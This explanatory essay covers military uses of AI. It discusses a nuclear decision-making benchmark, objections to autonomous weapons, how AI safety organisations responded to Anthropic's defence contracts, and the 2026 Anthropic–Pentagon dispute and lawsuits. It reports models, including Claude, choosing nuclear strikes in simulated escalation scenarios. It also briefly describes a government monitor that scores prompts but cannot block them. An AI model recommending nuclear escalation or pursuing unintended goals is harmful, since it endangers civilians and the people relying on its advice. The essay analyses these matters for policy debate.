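A later benchmark without such scoring produced much lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios by international relations experts to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Most of these answers were threats, and the model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

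These percentages are shares of answers, while Payne's are shares of whole games, so they are not directly comparable. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, or about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include nuclear use. That is far below 95 per cent, so the number of choices can't explain the whole difference. The scoring, the rivalry between the players and the choice of models probably explain much of the rest.

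Jensen and colleagues also found that a model often changed its answer when asked the same question again. The answers to all five attempts matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of a prompt could also affect a model's decision. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning a simulated board game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. It launched a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese, while several other models launched one almost every time in either language.

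Instability is the most useful finding for assessing defence contracts. An officer who asks a model for advice in a crisis will probably ask once, in one language and with one description of the situation, so she can't tell whether a slightly different question would have produced the opposite advice. This problem arises even when the model only gives advice and controls no weapon, which supports the disarmament groups' case for regulating decision support. It also gives safety researchers an example of how ordinary military use could contribute to a catastrophe without any AI system escaping control.

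### Would a perfectly reliable system be acceptable?

Better engineering might one day remove the instability, and with it some objections to military AI. Other objections would remain even if a system always did exactly what its user intended.

| Objection | Who makes it | Would it apply to a perfectly reliable system? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine should not decide to kill a person | Disarmament groups | Yes |
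| War becomes easier to start | Disarmament groups and some AI researchers | Yes |
| A ruler could use obedient machines for a coup or massacre | People in both camps | Yes |
| Nobody answers for an unlawful death | Disarmament groups | Partly, since people could still disagree about who had judged the attack |
| The system mistakes civilians for fighters | Disarmament groups and AI ethics critics | No |
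| A malfunction escalates a conflict | Both camps | No |
| The system pursues goals nobody intended | Safety researchers | No |

The first objection is the most clearly based on principle. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* argues that reducing people to data, and then harming them on that basis, deprives them of dignity. The coalition also says that letting a machine decide who lives "crosses a moral threshold", an objection that would apply even to a drone that never hit a civilian. Critics may reply that being killed by a careless soldier is no more dignified, and that reducing deaths matters more. The coalition often combines this objection with complaints about bias and error, which broadens its case but makes it harder to see how much of that case better technology could answer.

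Another objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make wars easier to start, a consequence that doesn't depend on the weapons making mistakes. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines lowers the political cost of an offensive war, so wars may become more frequent even if each one kills fewer civilians. Better weapons could make this worse. The paper also claims that this danger rests on fewer assumptions about future technology than the danger from superintelligent AI, which should appeal to safety researchers who want to work on nearer-term problems.

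Some effective altruists who support a treaty have made a related argument by comparing expected deaths. Suppose that using autonomous weapons in a war would spare 100,000 soldiers, and that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. If the weapons raised the probability of a nuclear war by more than one in 10,000, they would cause more deaths on average than they prevented. Nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely. The calculation shows how small an increase would cancel the benefit, but not that autonomous weapons would cause one.

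The main safety concern, by contrast, is about reliability in a broad sense. Unlike concern about ordinary errors, such as a weak model misreading a photograph, it may grow as systems improve. A very capable model with the wrong goals would be dangerous because it makes so few mistakes, so evidence that a new model makes fewer errors could reassure a targeting officer without reassuring a safety researcher.

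The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, raises both kinds of objection. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), it wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. Better engineering could make a weapon predictable enough to be allowed, but one that directly targets people would be prohibited however reliable it was.

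A company that refuses to supply autonomous weapons because its models are not yet reliable enough has accepted only the objection that the technology is unreliable. When Anthropic defended its limits in 2026, its chief executive relied partly on what the technology could "reliably and responsibly do". Safety researchers are familiar with that reasoning, and it could satisfy many of them. Disarmament groups would notice that it allows the company to change its mind when the models get better.

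## What explains the muted response?

The most obvious explanation for the muted response is that many safety researchers thought military use mattered little to catastrophic risk, but there are others. Safety organisations may have wanted to keep their access to officials, relied on money and jobs linked to the companies, or wanted America to stay ahead of China. They may also have had too few staff to comment on everything, or too little information, because the contracts were secret.

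All six sound plausible, so it is more useful to ask what else would be true if each were the main cause.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Military use matters little to catastrophic risk | Groups without ties to the companies were quiet too |
| Safety organisations wanted access to government | Groups that lobby in Washington were quieter than those that don't |
| They had funding, investment or career ties to Anthropic | The same groups criticised Google and OpenAI more |
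| They wanted the US to lead China | They welcomed the deals, and objected when China's army used similar models |
| They lacked staff and attention | The smallest groups said least, and everyone said more once the subject became big news |
| They didn't know the contract terms | Published rules drew more criticism than private contracts |

There is little evidence to test these predictions. For the seven safety organisations and four events, the record covers only a quarter of the 28 possible pairings. It shows a clear difference between the safety organisations and the disarmament groups only in the case of Google.

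### Money and jobs

Some of Anthropic's first investors also fund research on the risks of AI. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large investment round, worth $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and makes grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the largest funder of AI safety work.

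Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, and Tallinn invested again, according to Anthropic. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so Bankman-Fried's money can hardly explain what anyone said about defence contracts two years later. Tallinn and Moskovitz, however, were still funding safety work.

Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Holden Karnofsky, one of Coefficient Giving's founders, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours disclosed the funding, the marriage and the shares in a footnote to its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). The page for Rob Wiblin's 2026 defence of Anthropic on the 80,000 Hours podcast has no similar note.

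Safety organisations also send people to work at the companies. 80,000 Hours lists Anthropic on its website under "Top-recommended organisations", but its advice is more cautious. Its review of jobs at frontier AI companies, substantially updated in August 2024, gives the verdict "it's complicated". The review recommends some roles in safety research, policy and information security, and tells readers to avoid most other jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them. It also warns that high pay can make people stay too long and that social pressure from colleagues can change an employee's views.

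The review does not list military contracts among its concerns, although OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use seven months before the review was updated, and later edits mention events from 2025. It describes OpenAI's other troubles in some detail, including the firing and return of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the departure of senior safety staff. It has no comparable list of troubles at Anthropic, which had the highest score on AI Lab Watch, a site that rated how well companies guarded against extreme risks.

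In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic described complaining to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety without warning applicants about the companies' past behaviour. The critic thought some of the jobs looked more like lobbying or engineering support than safety work. A forum user later judged that the board listed only Anthropic roles that were at least vaguely related to safety, though some seemed to help only by making Anthropic more powerful.

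In at least one case, a career tie restricted what people could say. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. A safety researcher who had left on those terms would have taken a risk by objecting when OpenAI deleted its military ban in January 2024. The agreements do little to explain silence about later events, because OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry.

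### Did the ties protect Anthropic?

The 80,000 Hours review partly fits the prediction that groups with ties to Anthropic would be harder on its competitors. It criticises OpenAI more than Anthropic, although there was also more to write about OpenAI. But it leaves out both companies' military work, and a wish to protect Anthropic would not explain that omission.

The Future of Life Institute is a better test because Tallinn helped to found it. The institute criticised Google in February 2025, as predicted. But in the same item it implied that Anthropic had already given in on AI weapons, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to shield the company.

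The Center for AI Safety fits slightly better, because it said much more about OpenAI's change than about Anthropic's deal with Palantir. But its director's known tie was to xAI, not Anthropic. In 2026, its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* also carried unwelcome news about Anthropic, covering the company's removal of a core safety commitment alongside its dispute with the Pentagon.

This test is also weak because the same donors had ties to several companies. Tallinn had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in its early years. A group that depended on such donors might have softened its criticism of all three companies, and comparing its treatment of them would not reveal the bias.

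### The "moderate accelerationists" essay

The most detailed complaint about these ties is a 2025 essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted "as moderate accelerationists", meaning they had sped up AI development while offering flawed safety reasons for doing so. Its author thought the safety movement had been wrong to help them start a company.

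Dario Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several future colleagues at Anthropic published "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. According to the essay, no other company was then prepared to train models on so much text, and this work and GPT-3 drew competitors towards building larger ones. The author guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

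The essay then accuses Anthropic's founders of starting a second competitor and of lobbying to weaken a California safety bill. Anthropic had objected to letting the state penalise companies for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. The essay also complains that the company preferred voluntary safety policies, which it could rewrite when they became inconvenient.

Military work is the fourth of the essay's five charges. The essay argues that a company committed to safety should not build systems that kill people, and that Anthropic's leaders probably knew little about how agencies used Claude on classified networks. It also asks whether Amazon would still have invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024 if Anthropic had refused to serve the military through Amazon's cloud, but offers no evidence that the investment depended on this. The essay wrongly claims that Anthropic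 went ahead before OpenAI broke its own prohibition. OpenAI had deleted its ban ten months before the Palantir deal.

The strongest reply came from a LessWrong commenter, who argued that if everyone worried about AI risk refused to work on advanced models, the main effect would be to leave that work to people who cared less. The commenter thought refusing might slow progress a little, but that the time gained would not be worth it. The same reasoning could justify selling to the Pentagon, since a careful supplier may be better than a careless one.

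Tallinn wrote in the comments that Anthropic would have found other investors, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that he spends what he earns from AI on making it safer. He acknowledged that pointing to investors who shared its concerns might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

These replies are more convincing about Anthropic than about GPT-3. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 when Anthropic raised its first money, and it released ChatGPT after Anthropic's founders had left. For the earlier period, the essay's argument can draw on the example of Google, which had invented the type of model that GPT-3 used but, according to the essay, did not invest heavily until ChatGPT succeeded. An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that one of its main sources, the journalist Karen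 Hao, was unreliable about the company. But the employee did not have time to give details and relied partly on private information, so outsiders cannot check most of this rebuttal.

The essay shows that people in the safety movement helped to build Anthropic, but not that any of them kept quiet about Palantir for that reason. Its reception is more informative. Although the essay contained a direct complaint about military contracts, readers mostly argued about other things. One reader corrected the wording of its passage about the Israeli military, but the longer exchanges on LessWrong were about funding, the speed of AI progress, and Anthropic's board and safety policy.

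### Did safety researchers think the subject was minor?

Ben Pace and a self-described critic of Anthropic both played down the danger of the company's military work in the discussion of Hubinger's post. Neither had an obvious wish to protect Anthropic, so financial or career ties are unlikely to explain their views.

A commenter on the effective altruism forum doubted that Anthropic cutting ties with Palantir would much change when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The commenter also doubted that the Palantir deal was the best point at which to stop the United States from becoming a "soft dictatorship", and worried about what would happen if China won the race. The commenter thought people could try to change Anthropic in other ways, but that its leaders would have to act against their own interests and that Amodei probably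 did not feel accountable to effective altruists.

That last reason, futility, is not among the six explanations, but it could easily keep people quiet about a company they disapproved of. The comment also includes two of the six, the belief that military use matters little and the fear of China. One person can have several reasons for saying nothing, so looking for a single cause may be a mistake.

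PauseAI's protest outside OpenAI is the main evidence that belief does not fully explain the muted response. If belief were the main cause, groups without company ties, such as PauseAI, should have been quiet too. But PauseAI is only one organisation, and the responses of MIRI and ControlAI are mostly unknown.

By October 2026, the 80,000 Hours website listed great power conflict, extreme concentration of power and loss of control among its core problems. Military AI could affect all three, so an organisation with these priorities could criticise a defence contract without changing them.

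### Washington and Beijing

The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety both lobby in Washington, while PauseAI relies more on protest. PauseAI was the bluntest of the three, which fits the access explanation. The Future of Life Institute criticised Google despite its lobbying, which fits less well, but it was criticising a company and probably lost little goodwill among officials. Comparing how willing the groups were to criticise the Pentagon would be a stricter test of whether lobbying made them cautious.

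The direct evidence for this explanation comes from a later forum discussion of *Department of War*, in 2026. A commenter complained that effective altruists already had a bad reputation with half the American political spectrum, including the president and Elon Musk, and seemed determined to make it worse. So some people in the movement did worry about the political cost of speaking out. But in January 2024 Joe Biden was president, and his administration took an active interest in AI safety, so worry about Donald Trump's allies is unlikely to explain the response to OpenAI.

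Support for American leadership over China does not easily explain the silence. A group that wanted the United States to win a military race should have welcomed better models for the country's armed forces, but no organisation is on record as endorsing a contract. Opinion on the forums was also divided. One LessWrong commenter called Amodei the AI chief executive who had argued earliest and loudest for racing against China.

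The Center for AI Safety comes closest to the expected pattern. It treated the Chinese army's use of Llama as a safety problem, but not the American military's use of Claude. But it had earlier praised a Cold War agreement with the Soviet Union, which suggests that it wanted rivals to cooperate, and its concern about Llama could have been about downloadable models in general.

### Staff and attention

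Staff shortages alone explain little of the muted response. PauseAI depends heavily on volunteers and still organised a protest, which takes far more work than writing a critical paragraph. The Center for AI Safety published a full item on military uses of Llama in November 2024, so it had people who could write about the subject.

80,000 Hours also had enough staff to cover xAI, one of the Pentagon's new suppliers, when it thought the story important enough. According to its *Half-year update* (2026), its podcast team was growing to ten people, and its video team had released a film in October 2025 about an incident involving xAI's Grok.

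Limited attention is harder to rule out as an explanation. Anthropic announced the Palantir deal two days after Trump's election in November 2024, when people who worked on AI policy had plenty of other news to follow. The 80,000 Hours archive of material about Anthropic has 12 items, but none from between August 2024 and August 2025, when both the Palantir deal and the Pentagon's award were announced. The archive has nothing about Anthropic on any subject from those months, so the gap does not show that the organisation avoided covering military work. Two podcast episodes about the company followed in April 2026, after its dispute with the Pentagon had become major news.

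In 2025, 80,000 Hours also decided to focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go safely, because it thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030. That decision limited what its staff worked on, but it followed from a belief about which problems mattered most. Limited attention and belief therefore overlap as explanations, and an organisation's output alone cannot show which came first.

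### What did people know about the contracts?

The response may have been muted because outsiders knew too little about the contracts. They could not read Anthropic's contracts or the Pentagon's agreements, though anyone could compare OpenAI's and Google's rules before and after they changed. The published rules attracted more criticism, as would be expected if lack of information kept people quiet. PauseAI protested after OpenAI changed its policy, and the Future of Life Institute criticised Google's new principles, but no safety organisation is on record as criticising the private contracts in 2024 or 2025. The disarmament groups followed a similar pattern and responded most strongly to Google.

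Even someone who had read a contract might not have known what the military was doing. An article in Scientific American raised the question of whether anyone at Anthropic could tell where Claude's analysis ended and targeting began.

Some details became public only with the 2026 dispute. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin explained that Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited mass domestic surveillance and letting AI alone decide to kill, and that the company could not suddenly cut the military off from Claude. That last restriction would have mattered to anyone in 2024 who was counting on Anthropic to withdraw its model after serious misuse.

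Secrecy did not prevent all criticism, however. The deals were public, and forum users objected to the Palantir partnership after reading the announcement. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments*, in an August 2025 update, cites the Pentagon's agreements with all four companies as further evidence that AI and national security were becoming entangled. Safety organisations could have asked for the terms even if they did not know enough to condemn the deals.

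### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

The evidence is strongest against a simple shortage of staff and against support for American leadership as a general explanation. It cannot distinguish the effect of secrecy from that of ties to Anthropic, because both would produce the same pattern of criticism. OpenAI and Google, the two companies that safety organisations are known to have criticised, had changed published rules. Anthropic, which largely escaped criticism, had both private contracts and early investors who funded safety work.

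The Pentagon's awards could help distinguish between these two explanations, because all four companies had agreements that outsiders could not read. If safety organisations criticised the awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI but not Anthropic's, that would suggest ties mattered more. Secrecy would better explain silence about all four, though the organisations might also have stayed silent because they considered military contracts a minor issue. Too little is known about the responses in July 2025 to make the comparison.

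First-person accounts would help more, but few exist. Wei Dai, a prominent writer on LessWrong, said he had declined to invest in Anthropic partly because he did not want to become biased in its favour in his "thoughts and speech". A newcomer to the field reported hearing from a few people that Open Philanthropy had made it harder to advocate publicly for safety policies, for fear of the effect on Anthropic. The second account is hearsay, and neither was about defence contracts. No account was found from staff at a safety organisation who described deciding to stay silent about the contracts.

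Even honest accounts might not show whether people said little because of their beliefs or because of their ties to AI companies, since those ties can change what people believe. In the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, about a researcher's move from the funder to the company, a commenter recalled the argument that friends and colleagues who all hold the same belief distort a person's judgement more than owning shares does. Someone influenced this way would sincerely say that military use did not matter much.

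Karnofsky's career shows how hard it is to tell whether a job has influenced someone's views. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he argued that competitors would celebrate if Anthropic slowed down, because their own chances of winning would improve. He had a personal interest in Anthropic's success, but before he joined an AI company he had already written about how such companies could reduce risks, so his views may have led him to the job.

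Some people who were silent in public may also have acted in private. The "moderate accelerationists" essay pointed out that Amodei had waited three weeks before writing against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its author later added a correction that, according to someone with inside knowledge, Anthropic's staff had also been talking to senators. Safety researchers could likewise have objected to the Palantir deal privately to Anthropic.

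## What happened when the Pentagon demanded that the limits be removed?

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on how the armed forces used its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By early March 2026 the government had ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and had labelled Anthropic a risk to national security.

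Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits made public much that safety organisations could not have known in 2024. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

### What Anthropic's terms had become

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. This looks much looser than the terms of June 2024, when Anthropic said its ban on malicious cyber operations still applied to government customers. Few readers of that announcement would have thought the ban allowed authorised attacks on an enemy's network, though Anthropic could argue that such attacks are not malicious. The commenter on Hubinger's page who had predicted that the terms would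 not last was at least partly right. But the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare had applied to the Pentagon throughout.

The lawsuit also confirmed another forum commenter's suspicion from 2024 that Anthropic could not check whether its usage policy was being followed by the military. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for national security customers. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also cannot alter or switch off a model after delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit.

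### The demand

The Pentagon made its demand while it and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. It wanted a clause that let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". This clause, usually called the "all lawful purposes" clause, removes any limits a company sets beyond those in the law.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The order was part of a strategy memorandum on AI, under a heading that called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The demand therefore applied to OpenAI, Google and xAI as well.

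The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives a different origin for the demand, based on press reports. In these accounts, the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon asked AI companies for the clause in response to Anthropic's questions about how it was using Claude. But the court record shows that the Pentagon had already made its demand the previous autumn, so the Maduro operation cannot have started the dispute.

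Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, complained that one of its executives had raised questions with a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. That conversation may have worsened the dispute, but nobody has shown that Anthropic tried to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

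Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. For example, an agency might lawfully buy more location records than its analysts could ever read, and a model could turn them into a file on everyone in a city. He defended the limit on weapons on the grounds that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very grave.

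Michael thought Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. He said its leaders told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. But Michael's practical objection was reasonable, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's approval. The two sides could have addressed it by agreeing on the exceptions in advance.

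### The refusal and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts a supplier's part in defence contracts on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that it is essential.

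Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would stop a company that sewed army uniforms from using Claude to answer letters from its other customers.

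Hegseth also accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He was blaming the movement's ideas for the company's refusal, though the movement had hardly discussed the Palantir deal in 2024.

The formal designation was dated 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had finished the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, in which he called the company a "hostile party".

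### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced that it would supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, including with autonomous weapons. Anthropic had just lost its government business for keeping what sound like the same two limits.

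However, OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than it sounds. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can comply by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets. That commander would also be responsible for the attack, so a limit based on human responsibility does not clearly keep OpenAI's models out of such a weapon.

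Hegseth's January memorandum is another reason for doubt. Unless he made an exception for OpenAI, its contract had to allow any lawful use, so its limits could do little more than repeat existing law and Pentagon policy. The Pentagon can rewrite that policy, and Congress requires only that it report changes to the directive within 30 days and explain them.

In a message to his staff on 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei called the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater" and dismissed much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them as lies. OpenAI had just taken his company's customer, so the message is weak evidence about the contract, but it does show that he did not regard the two companies' limits as equivalent.

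### Two lawsuits under two laws

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The 2010 law protects sensitive military computer systems and defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert one. The 2018 law covers the danger that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works.

| | California case | Washington case |
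|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Other government actions at issue | Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
| First ruling | 26 March: court blocked the government's actions for the time being | 8 April: court refused to suspend the designation |
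| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Position in December 2026 | Judgment in force, and a news search found no report of an appeal against it | Anthropic's request for a rehearing apparently undecided |

The D.C. Circuit did not undo the California injunction when it refused to suspend the designation under the newer law. That designation was separate from the one in the California case, and the D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California. People have understandably confused the two cases, including the Congressional Research Service, which wrote in April that the refusal had undone the injunction.

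Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had imposed the penalty without first giving the company a hearing. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the 2010 law, which lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive systems but not forbid all defence contractors from dealing with it. She made her March injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

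In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the other designation. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The uniform maker may use Claude in work for its other customers. It is less clear whether it may use Claude for the payroll of staff who sew for the army, because the ban covers any part of performing a government contract.

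On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). A news search up to early December found no decision. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but they show that September's decision may not be final.

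### Why did the courts disagree?

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Katsas wrote that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He and Rao had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", and they accepted that Lin could reasonably find that the company had no hostile motive under the older law.

The majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulating the product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Safety researchers should find this the most worrying part of the decision, because frontier AI companies routinely train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. If such training is manipulation, the Pentagon could designate almost any of these companies. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected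 that "manipulate" comes after words about sabotage and malice, and should therefore cover only subversive or deceptive acts.

The majority also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. That fear has some basis, because Anthropic could train the next model to refuse more, although it cannot change one the Pentagon already has. Lin's findings suggest that the Pentagon was well protected against this, because it and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. If a new version refused too much, the Pentagon could keep the old one.

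The courts disagreed more directly about motive. Lin pointed out that the government kept negotiating after it had called Anthropic a danger, and later discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic and had not really feared sabotage. The appeals court noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company throughout Anthropic's years of public advocacy on AI safety, and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not anything Anthropic had said.

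Both sets of facts fit a simpler explanation, that Hegseth used the designation to force Anthropic to accept the clause. He had offered to drop the threat if the company agreed, which would make little sense if he believed it was a saboteur. But the company's public criticism also played some part. In his memorandum, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had increased, which makes it hard to accept the appeals court's view that speech had no causal role.

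Anthropic's own argument about reliability also hurt it. The company had refused autonomous weapons work partly because its models could make mistakes, which gave its opponents more to quote than an objection on principle would have. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November a think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier AI as a reason not to rehear the case.

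### Who supported Anthropic in court?

Anthropic's supporters in the Washington case included 149 former judges, former military leaders, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Google employees had protested against their own company's military work in 2018, and some now defended a competitor's right to set limits on such work.

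The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, also filed a joint brief. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they asked to take part in support of preliminary relief, which would have suspended the designation while the case went on. Both groups have long opposed mass surveillance, so one of Anthropic's two limits closely matched their work.

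Seventeen former national security officials made the argument closest to AI safety. In October they told the full court that the Pentagon had made its decision before finding reasons for it, since Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it. They warned that companies could not promise to develop products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that the designation could deprive the government of access to advanced models while it competed with China, but they did not argue for limits on military AI.

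None of the seven safety organisations in this comparison is named as filing a brief on the Washington docket up to August 2026, and neither is Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch. Their absence is weak evidence of how much they cared, because briefs are expensive and the judges had to decide what two procurement laws and the Constitution allowed. The judges could not have prohibited autonomous weapons, whichever side won.

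### How did disarmament groups react?

Human Rights Watch used the dispute to press for a treaty. Google's reversal had given it one reason to distrust voluntary rules, and the Anthropic case added another by showing that a government can punish a company for keeping them. Together the two cases make a strong argument that company policies are unreliable. But the Anthropic case also shows how hard a treaty would be to get, because the government that objected to two contractual limits would have to accept binding ones.

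The Future of Life Institute, which is part disarmament group and part AI safety organisation, commended the companies. But it wanted a global prohibition, and laws instead of contracts negotiated privately between a company and a department. As in its criticism of Google in 2025, it welcomed company restraint but considered it inadequate.

No statement by Stop Killer Robots turned up in the Washington docket or the legal coverage of the case, but those are unlikely places to find one, and the coalition may well have commented elsewhere. Its recently widened mandate gives it reason both to support Anthropic's limit on weapons and to criticise what the company still supplied.

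In their joint statement of June 2026, Amnesty and its allies set a standard that covered every step from finding a target to attacking it. Anthropic did not meet that standard, since it refused only the last step, in which a machine attacks without a person deciding that it should. The company had said that the Pentagon used its models for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

### How did safety organisations and writers react?

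AI safety organisations paid far more attention to this dispute than to the original contracts, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter and the 80,000 Hours podcast show.

Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is widely read by people who worry about AI, wrote about the dispute before the ban. His post concentrated on the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, whereas the question in 2024 had been whether Anthropic should have sold Claude to the military at all.

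Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours defended Anthropic's supporters against the charge that they were hypocritical, naive and anti-democratic. On hypocrisy, he argued convincingly that wanting regulation does not mean accepting every demand. Regulators normally make general rules that apply to all companies and that courts can review, whereas Hegseth threatened one company over one contract.

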